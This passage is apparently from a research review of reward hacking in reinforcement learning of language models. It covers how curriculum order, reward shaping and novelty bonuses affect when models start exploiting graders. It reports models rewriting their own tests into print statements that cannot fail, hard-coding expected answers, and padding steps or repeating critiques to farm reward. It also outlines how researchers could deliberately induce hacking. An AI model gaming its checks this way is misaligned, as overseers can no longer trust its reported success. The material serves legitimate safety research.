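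## How the order of ordinary tasks changes when hacking begins

A curriculum can affect hacking even when nobody designed it to teach an exploit. Developers who train models on ordinary coding problems often start with easy ones and move on to hard ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), for example, sorts problems by the percentage of 32 attempts in which the model solves them. Easy problems are solved in 81% to 91% of attempts, medium ones in 41% to 59% and hard ones in 5% to 16%. The gentler of its two schedules lasts 40,000 steps, with 80% easy problems in the first 7,500 steps and 80% hard problems in the last 10,000.

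At the starting solve rates, honest successes would fall from about 77% of attempts in the first stage to about 20% in the last, although training should raise the later figure. If the environment has a loophole, the exploit would compete with far fewer honest successes in the last stage.

### The runs

*SimHack* tests how task order and other settings affect hacking. It trains Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, in 325 runs covering 33 combinations of settings. The runs produced more than 19.3 million recorded rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

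Most of the runs, 305 of them, used 992 problems with the run_tests() loophole described earlier, which lets the model write its own grader. The other 20 used 950 problems whose prompts show some example tests and ask for the most minimal code that passes them, so the model can hard-code the expected answers. The reward has the same form in both environments:

r = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the full tests or the loophole check],

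where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. They tie, unlike in Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, where the exploit earned extra and spread sooner when the visible task was already solved or out of reach.

The researchers label every rollout as correct, hacking or other, and use the usual threshold for onset, which is half of rollouts labeled as hacking. In the run_tests() environment, the hacking label covers any rollout that defines a test weak enough to accept wrong code, even if the attempt fails or the solution happens to be correct. At onset, therefore, fewer than half of the rollouts may have earned their reward dishonestly. The hard-coding label is stricter because it requires the code to pass every visible example and fail every hidden test.

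### A simulator of training

Because full runs are expensive, the researchers built a simulator that tracks what the model does on each problem and ignores its billions of weights. It starts from three probabilities per problem, for a correct, hacking or other rollout, estimated by sampling the untrained model. It then repeats three operations:

1. Pick the problems that the planned curriculum schedules for this step.
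2. Draw the planned number of rollouts for each problem at random from its current probabilities, and calculate each rollout's advantage over the others on that problem.
3. Use those outcomes to update the probabilities for every problem, including ones that weren't in the batch.

The update works on log-odds. Each problem has two offsets, one for correct and one for hacking, which record how far training has moved each behaviour relative to "other". In simplified form, each offset Δ changes by

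change in Δ = η × (A × Δ + b),

where η follows the learning rate. A determines how much the batch amplifies or reverses changes that training has already made, and b adds new change. Both depend on the batch's outcomes and on fitted numbers for each problem, which describe how strongly its outcomes affect other problems and how strongly theirs affect it. A successful hack on one problem can thus make hacking more likely on another that the run hasn't reached yet.

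Real models show the same kind of spillover because all problems update the same weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated the effect with a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. Before training, the planted answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. When each planted answer worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems penalised it. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16%, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the answer made almost no difference.

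Rewriting run_tests() is like giving one answer that works on every problem. It succeeds whenever the rewritten test passes, so success on one problem reinforces its use on the others.

### How well the simulator predicts onset

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model in one random order, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the 4B model. They checked these predictions by running each recipe ten times. For comparison, they also used the median of five real runs to predict the median of the other five.

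| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Simulator's error | Error when five real runs predict five others |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, different from the fitted runs | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, same as the fitted runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems that the untrained model hacks most come first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems that the untrained model hacks most come last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
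| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The last column shows how much onset varies by chance. Even an average over five runs poorly predicts the next five, so a single run with each of two curricula is weak evidence about which is safer. The simulator's ranking of the recipes also correlated better with the observed order (0.85) than the ranking from the five real runs did (0.67).

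The perfect score for the lower learning rate is probably an artefact. When a run never reaches onset, *SimHack* records the run's last step as the onset, so any method that predicts no onset gets the answer exactly right. Without the lower-learning-rate recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A cautious developer would care more about runs that start hacking unusually early than about the median run. The researchers therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, and penalized late guesses more heavily than early ones. On that measure the simulator scored 7.9%, nearly the same as the 8.3% for the five real runs.

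How much compute the method saves depends on how many recipes a developer wants to compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for one run of the 4B model. The simulator also requires starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling each of the 992 problems 1,024 times. This produced about a million responses, roughly as many as 20 training runs of average length generate with the default batch. Sampling takes less compute than training, but the method is worthwhile mainly for a developer with dozens of candidate recipes.

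### What moved the onset

A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that rarely hacked. Lyu and colleagues could tell from starting rates which exploit would take off first, but they compared exploits within the same run, with the model, tasks and settings held constant. Starting rates may predict which exploit will take off first in a run, but not how long it will take in a different setup.

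Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem, which *SimHack* attributes to the extra chances of finding a rare hack. The GRPO formula suggests that this effect grows more slowly than the number of rollouts. If a problem has no honest successes and an exploit with a tiny probability p, a group of G rollouts contains a single hack with a probability of about G × p. The update from such a group is proportional to √(G − 1)/G, so the expected update toward the exploit is proportional to p × √(G − 1). Quadrupling the group from 16 to 64 rollouts only about doubles this expected update. Hacking could therefore begin after fewer steps but more total rollouts, and a comparison based only on steps would miss this.

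Hacking also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many of the alternative orders. To find safer orders, the researchers used the simulator to select four promising curricula from a set they had designed by hand. They tested these in real runs against four baselines: random order, easy problems first, and the most hack-prone problems either first or last. On average, hacking began 96.6% later with the selected curricula than with the baselines, or after nearly twice as many steps. The models also wrote slightly more correct code before hacking began, a relative gain of 4.7%.

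All eight curricula drew on the same set of problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the delay. The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether the simulator can rank similar curricula. The simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the real onsets, but placing the four selected curricula after the four baselines and ordering them at random within each group would give an average correlation of 0.76. *SimHack* also doesn't describe the selected curricula, so other researchers can't repeat the test or look for what the four have in common.

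### Competition from honest solutions

The researchers suggest that the easy-first result may occur because that order concentrates hard problems late in training. Honest successes on hard problems are rare and would compete only weakly with hacks the model has already discovered.

Reordering the problems changes only when the model sees each one, so the explanation depends on timing. In a random order, most batches contain some easy problems, so an update that reinforces a hack on a hard problem usually reinforces honest solutions too. In the last part of an easy-first order, many updates in a row include no easy problems to reinforce honest solutions, and hacking may become common before easy problems return.

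A mathematical model by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, helps show what the counterweight consists of. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The log-odds of a hack relative to a correct response then change at the rate

p(1 − p) × (L + q × D).

D is never negative and measures how much the updates that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct responses. L is positive if learning to be correct rather than wrong also pushes the model toward hacks, and negative if it pushes the model away from them.

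Suppose hacks make up 0.2% of responses in both a hard batch and an easy batch, while correct solutions make up 2% of the hard batch and 50% of the easy one. If L and D are the same in both, the direct push toward hacks, p(1 − p) × q × D, is only about twice as strong in the hard batch, but the term containing L is nearly 12 times weaker. In this model, honest successes therefore suppress hacking mostly if L is negative, meaning that practice at correct solutions leads the model away from the exploit. The formula describes a single moment, and L and D can change as training proceeds.

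Experiments that changed how often the model could solve problems honestly support the explanation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on three equal-sized problem sets with the run_tests() loophole. The model initially solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking. On the easy set, six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later. The later start is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The difference between ten and six runs is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

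Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, which raises the average reward a hack has to beat. The first 50 hacks had a smaller advantage, and the time between the first hack and widespread hacking grew. The overall delay was too small to be statistically significant.

Easy and hard problems differ in other ways, so the closest test of the cause keeps the problems the same. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that could rewrite their own tests. At first the models often tried this and failed because their code couldn't pass the checks they wrote. They went back to solving problems, then returned to hacking after about 25 steps, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail.

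Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest reward was scarce. To test this, they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This fits the competition account well, but the cap also slowed the models' progress at honest coding, which could have encouraged hacking by itself. In another test, easier problems kept Phi-4-mini from returning to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it.

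Hard problems may also make a model more likely to attempt a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied the difficulty of three puzzle games, such as by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty across most of the five models and the three games. The models weren't being trained during these tests, so competition between rollouts can't explain the increase. An easy-first curriculum could therefore hasten hacking because its later problems prompt more hacking attempts, yield fewer honest successes, or both.

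Two comparisons would help separate these causes. One would keep the easy-first order but replace four of the 16 problems in each late batch with easy ones. If competition is the cause, this should delay hacking on the remaining hard problems, even if each still prompts as many attempts at the start. The other would use a random order but limit the number of correct rollouts. If hacking then began as early as it does with easy problems first, a shortage of honest successes would be enough to explain the result.

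Some of the evidence may already exist. *SimHack* collected 1,024 responses to each problem from the untrained model, enough to check whether it tries to hack hard problems more often than easy ones. It also recorded which problems appeared at each step. At 16 problems per step, one pass through all 992 takes 62 steps, and the 4B runs lasted about three passes on average. If the competition account is right and the order repeats on each pass, hacking should rise fastest near the end of a pass and slow down when easy problems return.

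### Hastening or delaying hacking on purpose

A researcher who needs a model that hacks can group hard problems together, sample more rollouts for each and raise the learning rate. Golechha and colleagues similarly chose problems that even a much stronger model rarely solved. These changes have an advantage over worked examples and documents because they don't reveal the exploit to the model. But the resulting model may be worse at programming. Wong and colleagues found that models trained on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher on honest coding than those trained on the hard set, even when they had learned to hack.

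A developer who wants honest coding can make the opposite changes and stop the run when hacking begins to spread. Training on the easy set did more than delay hacking. When Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rates barely changed, perhaps because models that solve most of their problems gain little by hacking them. For the four selected curricula, there is evidence that they postpone hacking but no comparable evidence that they prevent it.

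A developer could also use the simulator to choose which problems to inspect. It estimates how strongly a hack on each problem spreads to others. The top-ranked problem in the hard-coding environment is to count the ways to colour a grid, and the example solution returns stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Such open hard-coding was rare at first, so counting hacks before training would have understated its importance. *SimHack* reports no figures for runs with high-ranked problems removed.

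All of this requires a known exploit, because the simulator learns from runs in which a detector labelled the hacks and can't forecast one that the detector misses. The simulator is also fitted to particular problems, so a developer who adds new ones needs new reference runs. The tests of task order used only the run_tests() loophole, which works on every problem. Task order might have a different effect on an exploit that works on only some problems, since training would discourage it each time it failed.

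## Shaping the reward toward an exploit

Whereas a curriculum breaks an exploit into separate tasks, reward shaping keeps the original task and adds a reward for each move toward the exploit, so a rollout that gets halfway earns some reward. For the three-move exploit, a researcher could reward the model once for locating the file of expected outputs and again for reading it. At the odds assumed earlier, some rollouts would earn the first of these rewards in almost every training step, while the full exploit would take about 1,950 training steps on average to appear.

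Developers already shape language models' rewards for ordinary purposes. Yang and colleagues list rewards for response length, formatting, style, grammar and progress through a problem, and warn that every added reward gives the model something new to exploit. A researcher who adds a reward to steer a model toward one exploit may therefore find that the model exploits the added reward instead.

### Driving in circles

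In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned the reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

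Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and the goal at the end, in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can earn more this way than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, going forward and back gives −2, as it did before the shaping.

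### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a general version of this repair always works. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. (For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything that has followed it so far.) Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a shaping reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

on top of the task's own reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, but nearly all language-model training sets it to 1. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this shaping is also optimal without it, and vice versa. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, this holds even if the potentials are wrong or change during training.

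Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for attempts that end. Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

Σᵢ γⁱ [γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the learner enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The learner can't change where it starts, so shaping changes the total reward of every attempt from that start by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

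The final potential has to be zero for this to work. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the last move earns 1,000 in the first case and 110 in the second, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward. The condition also applies to attempts that run out of time. When a response reaches the length limit, the designer has to count the potential of its last state as zero for that response.

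Suppose the model reaches an exploit worth 1 through two intermediate states, A and B. Let γ = 1, Φ(A) = 0.3 and Φ(B) = 0.6, with a potential of zero at the start and at every ending. The step to A earns 0.3, the step to B earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the exploit earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The table compares these rewards with a plain bonus of 0.3 for every arrival at A.

| What the model does | Task's own reward | With potential-based shaping | With the plain bonus |
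|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at A | 0 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.3 |
| Goes through A and B to the exploit | 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 | 1.3 |
| Returns to A until it has arrived five times, then stops | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The model keeps the plain bonus when it stops at A, and if it can leave and come back, it can get more reward by returning to A repeatedly than from the exploit. Giving the bonus only on the first arrival prevents this. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which attempts the learner prefers. In this example, the one-time bonus raises the exploit's total reward to 1.3, above the 1 for an honest solution, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the two tied.

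Potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. The paper compares a learner that receives shaping with an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by the state's potential, Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on differences between the Q-values in a state, as it does in almost all such algorithms.

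In the example, shaping is like starting with value estimates of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. When the learner first reaches A, it raises its estimate for the step that led there, even though it has never reached the exploit. Later experience corrects the estimates, so the potentials affect where the learner searches first but not what it should eventually learn to do.

The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora warns that estimates that start too low can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which the designer usually doesn't know. For a task in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, Klassen describes a practical substitute, a potential that rises with each flag. The same approach would suit an exploit with ordered steps.

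The theorem also doesn't rule out problems during training. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) claims policy invariance for its bonus, but still caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers, in case the model maximizes it at the expense of the task. The theorem doesn't cover systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the dense reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad reward from such a system can change which policy is optimal.

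### Why the payments cancel under GRPO

GRPO keeps no Q-values. It compares whole responses and, as Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) note in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, gives every token in a response the same advantage. Potential-based shaping then has no effect, because the shaping terms form a telescoping sum. This is a derivation rather than an experimental result.

Consider a group of rollouts on one prompt. They all start from the same state, so they share the same Φ(s₀), and they all end with a potential of zero. If rollout i earns r_i from the task, its shaped total is r_i − Φ(s₀). The group's mean falls by the same Φ(s₀) and its standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantage is

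A_i = [(r_i − Φ(s₀)) − (mean − Φ(s₀))] / (standard deviation) = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

which is what it was without shaping. If all sixteen rollouts fail and five of them get as far as B, all sixteen still have an advantage of zero.

The derivation makes three assumptions. The trainer must add up each response's rewards, using the same discount factor as the shaping formula, before it compares responses. Every rollout must end with a potential of zero, including those that hit the length limit. A state must have the same potential when the model enters it as when the model leaves. The last assumption can fail if another language model assigns the potentials, because it may give the same state a different score each time.

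If the final potential is not zero, the shaping's only effect is a bonus on the finished response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a second model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. The prompt alone scores zero, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the complete response. The paper presents this as leaving the optimal policy unchanged, which seems inconsistent with Grześ's condition, because two equally correct responses with different reasoning scores would no longer earn the same reward.

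Potential-based shaping can make an unseen exploit easier to find only if the trainer credits steps separately, and even that may not be enough. The table shows the credit for a rollout that reaches B and then stops, in a group where every rollout fails.

| How the trainer assigns credit | Step to A | Step to B | Stopping at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each step gets its own reward plus all later rewards | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
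| Each step gets only its own shaping reward | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

In the second row, each step's credit equals the task reward still to come minus the potential of the current state. Going from A to B and stopping at A both get a credit of −0.3, so the update does not favour B. Subtracting a number that depends only on the current state is a standard way to reduce noise in these updates, and it leaves the average update unchanged. The shaping still does not steer the model toward an exploit that no rollout has completed.

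Only the third row moves the model toward the exploit. *PGPO* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents on legitimate multi-turn tasks, by converting one-step differences in potential into an advantage. It estimates the potentials from the results of the group's own rollouts. If no rollout has reached an exploit, those results presumably provide no evidence that A and B are worth reaching, so a researcher would have to set their potentials by hand.

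The theorem doesn't apply to this kind of credit, because it concerns the total reward and the trainer here looks at one step at a time. If the potentials rise toward a dead end, the model learns to go there. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, also learns an estimate of each state's value. If a trainer uses that estimate in place of some of the later rewards, potential-based shaping can in principle both guide the search and preserve the best policy. But Yang and colleagues note that most current practice uses methods without such an estimate.

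### How models farm plain bonuses

Plain bonuses do not cancel. If fifteen rollouts earn nothing and one earns 0.3 for reaching A, training reinforces that rollout as strongly as if it had completed the exploit. Once nearly every rollout reaches A, the bonus for A no longer distinguishes them, and training reinforces the ones that also earn the bonus for B. A series of one-time bonuses therefore works much like a curriculum within a single task, provided the model can't earn them in some other way.

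Models trained on legitimate tasks have often found other ways to increase their reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They rewarded it for correct answers and also for each reasoning step, which was scored by a process reward model. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote short, empty steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It then continued with single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even useless steps had positive scores, so the model could always increase its reward by adding another. The response's total reward was 146.42. Models trained this way solved fewer problems than models rewarded only for correct answers.

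The researchers tried two remedies, and both made training more stable in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so bad steps are penalized but good steps get no reward. The other uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. Most of the scores then cancel in the sum, as in potential-based shaping, so repeating a step gains almost nothing.

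Changing how the trainer combines step scores can replace one exploit with another. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that included the average step score led models to split simple operations into many small steps, which raised the share of correct steps. Dividing the reward by the number of steps led models to put the whole solution into one step and score one out of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes such exploits to adding up future step rewards, and proposes judging each step by the lowest reward that follows it. It also describes models that learned to produce a single very long step.

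*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case outside mathematics. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it when its points matched those in human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique many times, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, they told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

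*Cliff* (2026) gives credit for the part of a solution before the first mistake. It states two conditions that together prevent a model from gaining reward by lengthening its response. A correct solution must always earn more than an incorrect one, and an incorrect solution must not earn more by extending its correct opening. Applied to an exploit, the first condition would mean that completing it always earns more than any partial attempt. One-time bonuses of 0.3 for A and 0.3 for B satisfy this condition, since a partial attempt can earn at most 0.6. They break the second condition, because an attempt that continues from A to B earns more than one that stops at A. But *Cliff* notes that a longer attempt is a hack only if the added text is padding or repetition, and one-time bonuses don't reward either.

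### Paying for steps toward a chosen exploit

All these experiments used step rewards to encourage honest work. No published experiment appears to have shaped a language model step by step toward a chosen exploit. The closest ones reward the finished behaviour. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models for 100 training steps with a planted reward for the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to use the word sooner than models that didn't, but both ended up using it in nearly every response. Prime Intellect's hidden reward for "silver" and the quirk bonuses of Wang and colleagues have the same design.

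Such experiments can measure how quickly a model learns a planted exploit, but not whether the environment's own reward would have led it to cheat, because the researcher added the reward for the behaviour. Bonuses for steps toward a real loophole can create the same problem. If one rollout uses an exploit on a problem that all the others solve honestly, and every rollout earns a reward of 1, training doesn't reinforce the exploit. One-time bonuses of 0.3 each for steps A and B raise the exploit's reward to 1.6, so training does reinforce it, and if it then spreads, it does so because of the bonuses.

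A researcher could avoid this by rewarding only the furthest point a rollout reaches, for example 0.3 for stopping at A, 0.6 for stopping at B, and 1 for either the exploit or an honest solution. The finished exploit then earns the same reward as an honest solution, as it did originally. In Grześ's formula, this shaping has a nonzero final potential, so it can still change the best policy. For example, a model that solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts would get a higher average reward by stopping at B every time, which always earns 0.6.

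Smaller partial rewards reduce this problem with little downside under GRPO. Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts, three solve the task, one stops at B and twelve get no reward. If the reward for stopping at B is 0.6, that rollout has an advantage of +0.94, and training reinforces it alongside the honest solutions. If the reward is 0.1, its advantage is −0.24, and training discourages it. But when the other fifteen rollouts all get no reward, the one that stops at B has an advantage of +3.87 with either reward. The smaller reward therefore still guides the search on tasks the model can't solve, and mostly avoids reinforcing rollouts that stop at B on tasks it can.

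The researcher also needs a reliable way to detect each step toward the exploit, but some steps can be part of honest work. A programmer might open a test file to check the expected output format. A bonus for opening the file would reinforce this legitimate use as well as cheating, and a count of how often the model opens it would overstate the model's progress toward the exploit.

### Removing the bonus

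The usual way to keep the benefit of shaping without its distortion is to taper the bonus to zero and finish training on the task's own reward. Zhao and colleagues tested this on film-trailer editing. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on four kinds of task, ranging from choosing shots to a final edit of sound and transitions. The final edit typically took more than 60 turns. One model judged the finished work, and another scored each turn.

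With the turn reward at a fixed weight, the model first learned to use its tools better and to look at the footage. Later it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its turn rewards kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. In another run, the researchers kept the same weight for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten, and trained on the outcome alone for the last 20. This model scored 0.293 on the final-edit task, against 0.239 for the fixed weight and 0.201 for outcome-only training. Its average over all tasks was 0.447, against 0.413 for outcome-only training. The researchers tested each trained model four times, which reduces noise in the scores but doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

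How the trainer applies the weight matters. Zhao and colleagues calculate the two advantages separately and then combine them:

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × turn advantage.

Lowering λ therefore weakens the turn reward steadily. If a researcher instead adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.3 in any group where the rest of the reward is the same for every response. In those groups, the bonus would keep its full strength until it reached zero. Applying it to a shrinking share of prompts would reduce its effect more smoothly.

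The timing can also determine whether the behaviour lasts. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a manipulation task where success is rare. They first used a dense reward for progress, then switched abruptly to the task's reward. They averaged their results over eight runs.

| Reward schedule | Peak success | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
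| Dense reward first, early switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward first, switch twice as late | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Early switch, smoothed with potential-based shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The early switch worked best, but even then the final success rate was less than half the peak. Reporting only the peak would have overstated what survived. The smoothed version, which took its potentials from value estimates learned under the old reward, retained much less. Wu and colleagues suggest that such estimates can be stale or noisy. They also caution that no single schedule was best for every set of rewards they tried.

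The equivalent check for an exploit is to remove every bonus, continue training on the environment's own reward, and track how often the model uses the exploit. The check needs to start before the model exploits every problem, because a group in which every rollout succeeds provides no training signal. The exploit can then persist simply because no update discourages it.

It is better to remove the bonus while the exploit is still in the minority. When the exploit makes up 10% of rollouts, most groups of sixteen still contain both exploits and other attempts. If it then becomes more common without the bonus, the environment's own reward is probably sustaining it. The test should use the environment's original mix of problems, because honest attempts would rarely succeed on unusually hard ones, which would favor the exploit.

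Two control runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would use the same bonuses and schedule in a copy of the environment with the loophole closed. If the model keeps opening the file of expected outputs after the bonuses end, the habit comes from the shaping. The other would train for the same number of steps with the loophole open and no bonuses, to check whether the model would have found the exploit anyway.

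If the exploit dies out instead, the researcher may have removed the bonus too soon. If the bonus raised the exploit from one in a million rollouts to one in a thousand, it would still appear only about once every two steps in batches of 512. Patterns in the runs of Lyu and colleagues needed about two examples per step. The researcher could extend the bonus until the exploit earns several rewards per step, then remove it again. This would show whether the exploit had been too rare or whether the environment doesn't reward it enough to sustain it.

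## Novelty bonuses and random network distillation

Reward shaping requires the researcher to know the steps that lead to an exploit. A novelty bonus doesn't. The trainer gives the learner extra reward for reaching states that it has rarely or never reached before, so the training reward becomes

r = task reward + β × novelty bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. If no rollout has yet opened the file of expected outputs, the first one to do so earns a bonus, even if the model never uses what it finds there. Researchers developed these bonuses mainly for video games and small grid worlds, and nearly all the experiments in this section come from those settings.

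### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the learner has visited state s. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s) as bonuses used in earlier work. With 1/√n(s), the first visit to a state gives a bonus of 1, the fourth gives 0.5 and the hundredth gives 0.1, so the learner has less and less incentive to return.

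Counting visits works in a grid of a few hundred squares but fails when states rarely repeat exactly. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, and changing any one of them creates a new state. Nearly every count is then 1, so nearly every state earns the same bonus, and the bonus doesn't guide the search.

Pseudo-counts are one repair. The trainer fits a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen now, and ρ′ the probability it would have if the model trained on that screen once more. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the pseudo-count as

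N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ),

with a bonus of 1/√N̂. For a familiar screen, one more example barely changes the probability, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is high. Suppose a screen has never appeared before but resembles earlier ones, with ρ = 0.005 and ρ′ = 0.006. Its pseudo-count is about 5 and its bonus about 0.45, as if the learner had already been there five times.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

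Another approach trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses its prediction error as the novelty bonus. The error should be large in unfamiliar states and shrink as the network sees more examples.

But prediction errors have other causes. The network may lack information it needs or be too simple for the task, or the next state may be random. Practice can't remove errors caused by randomness, so the bonus never runs out. The standard example is a television showing static, which a curious agent would watch indefinitely. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent in a simulated maze became "addicted" to watching such a screen. Similarly, a model rewarded for surprising program output could keep collecting the bonus by printing random numbers.

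The noise can be less obvious. Burda and colleagues trained a curious agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the predictor couldn't forecast whether one more step would take the agent across, so its error stayed high.

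A surprise bonus can also be too uniform across states to guide exploration. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that its early curiosity method lowered the score on Q*bert. After a dramatic change in the game, the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, and almost every state received nearly the same bonus.

### How random network distillation works

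Random network distillation (RND) keeps the idea of prediction error but changes what the network has to predict. Burda and colleagues use two networks that receive the same observation. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output, which is a list of numbers with no meaning of its own. The bonus for reaching state s′ is the squared error,

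bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The target always gives the same output for the same input, so a particular frame of static becomes predictable after enough views. The designer can also give both networks the same architecture, so that the predictor can in principle match the target. This removes two of the unwanted sources of error, randomness and a predictor too simple for its task. The remaining error comes mostly from having seen few similar observations, and that part indicates novelty.

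In outline, training goes as follows:

1. Create the two networks with random weights and freeze the target.
2. Take random actions for a short while to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each input value.
3. Let the agent play 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game, recording the task reward and the bonus at every step.
4. Divide the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sums.
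5. Compute advantages for the task reward and for the bonus separately, then add them.
6. Update the policy on the combined advantage with PPO, and train the predictor on a random quarter of the new observations.
7. Return to step 3.

Burda and colleagues repeated this loop 30,000 times. Each step covers four frames of the game, so a run used 1.97 billion frames.

The second step matters more here than in most training because the target's weights are frozen, so the target cannot adjust to inputs that are too large or too small, as an ordinary network can. If the inputs are badly scaled, its outputs may hardly differ from one observation to the next and so carry little information about what is new. The trainer therefore subtracts the running mean from each input, divides by the running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The scaling in step 4 is needed because prediction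 errors vary greatly between games and over the course of training. Without it, a value of β that suited one game would be far too large or too small for another.

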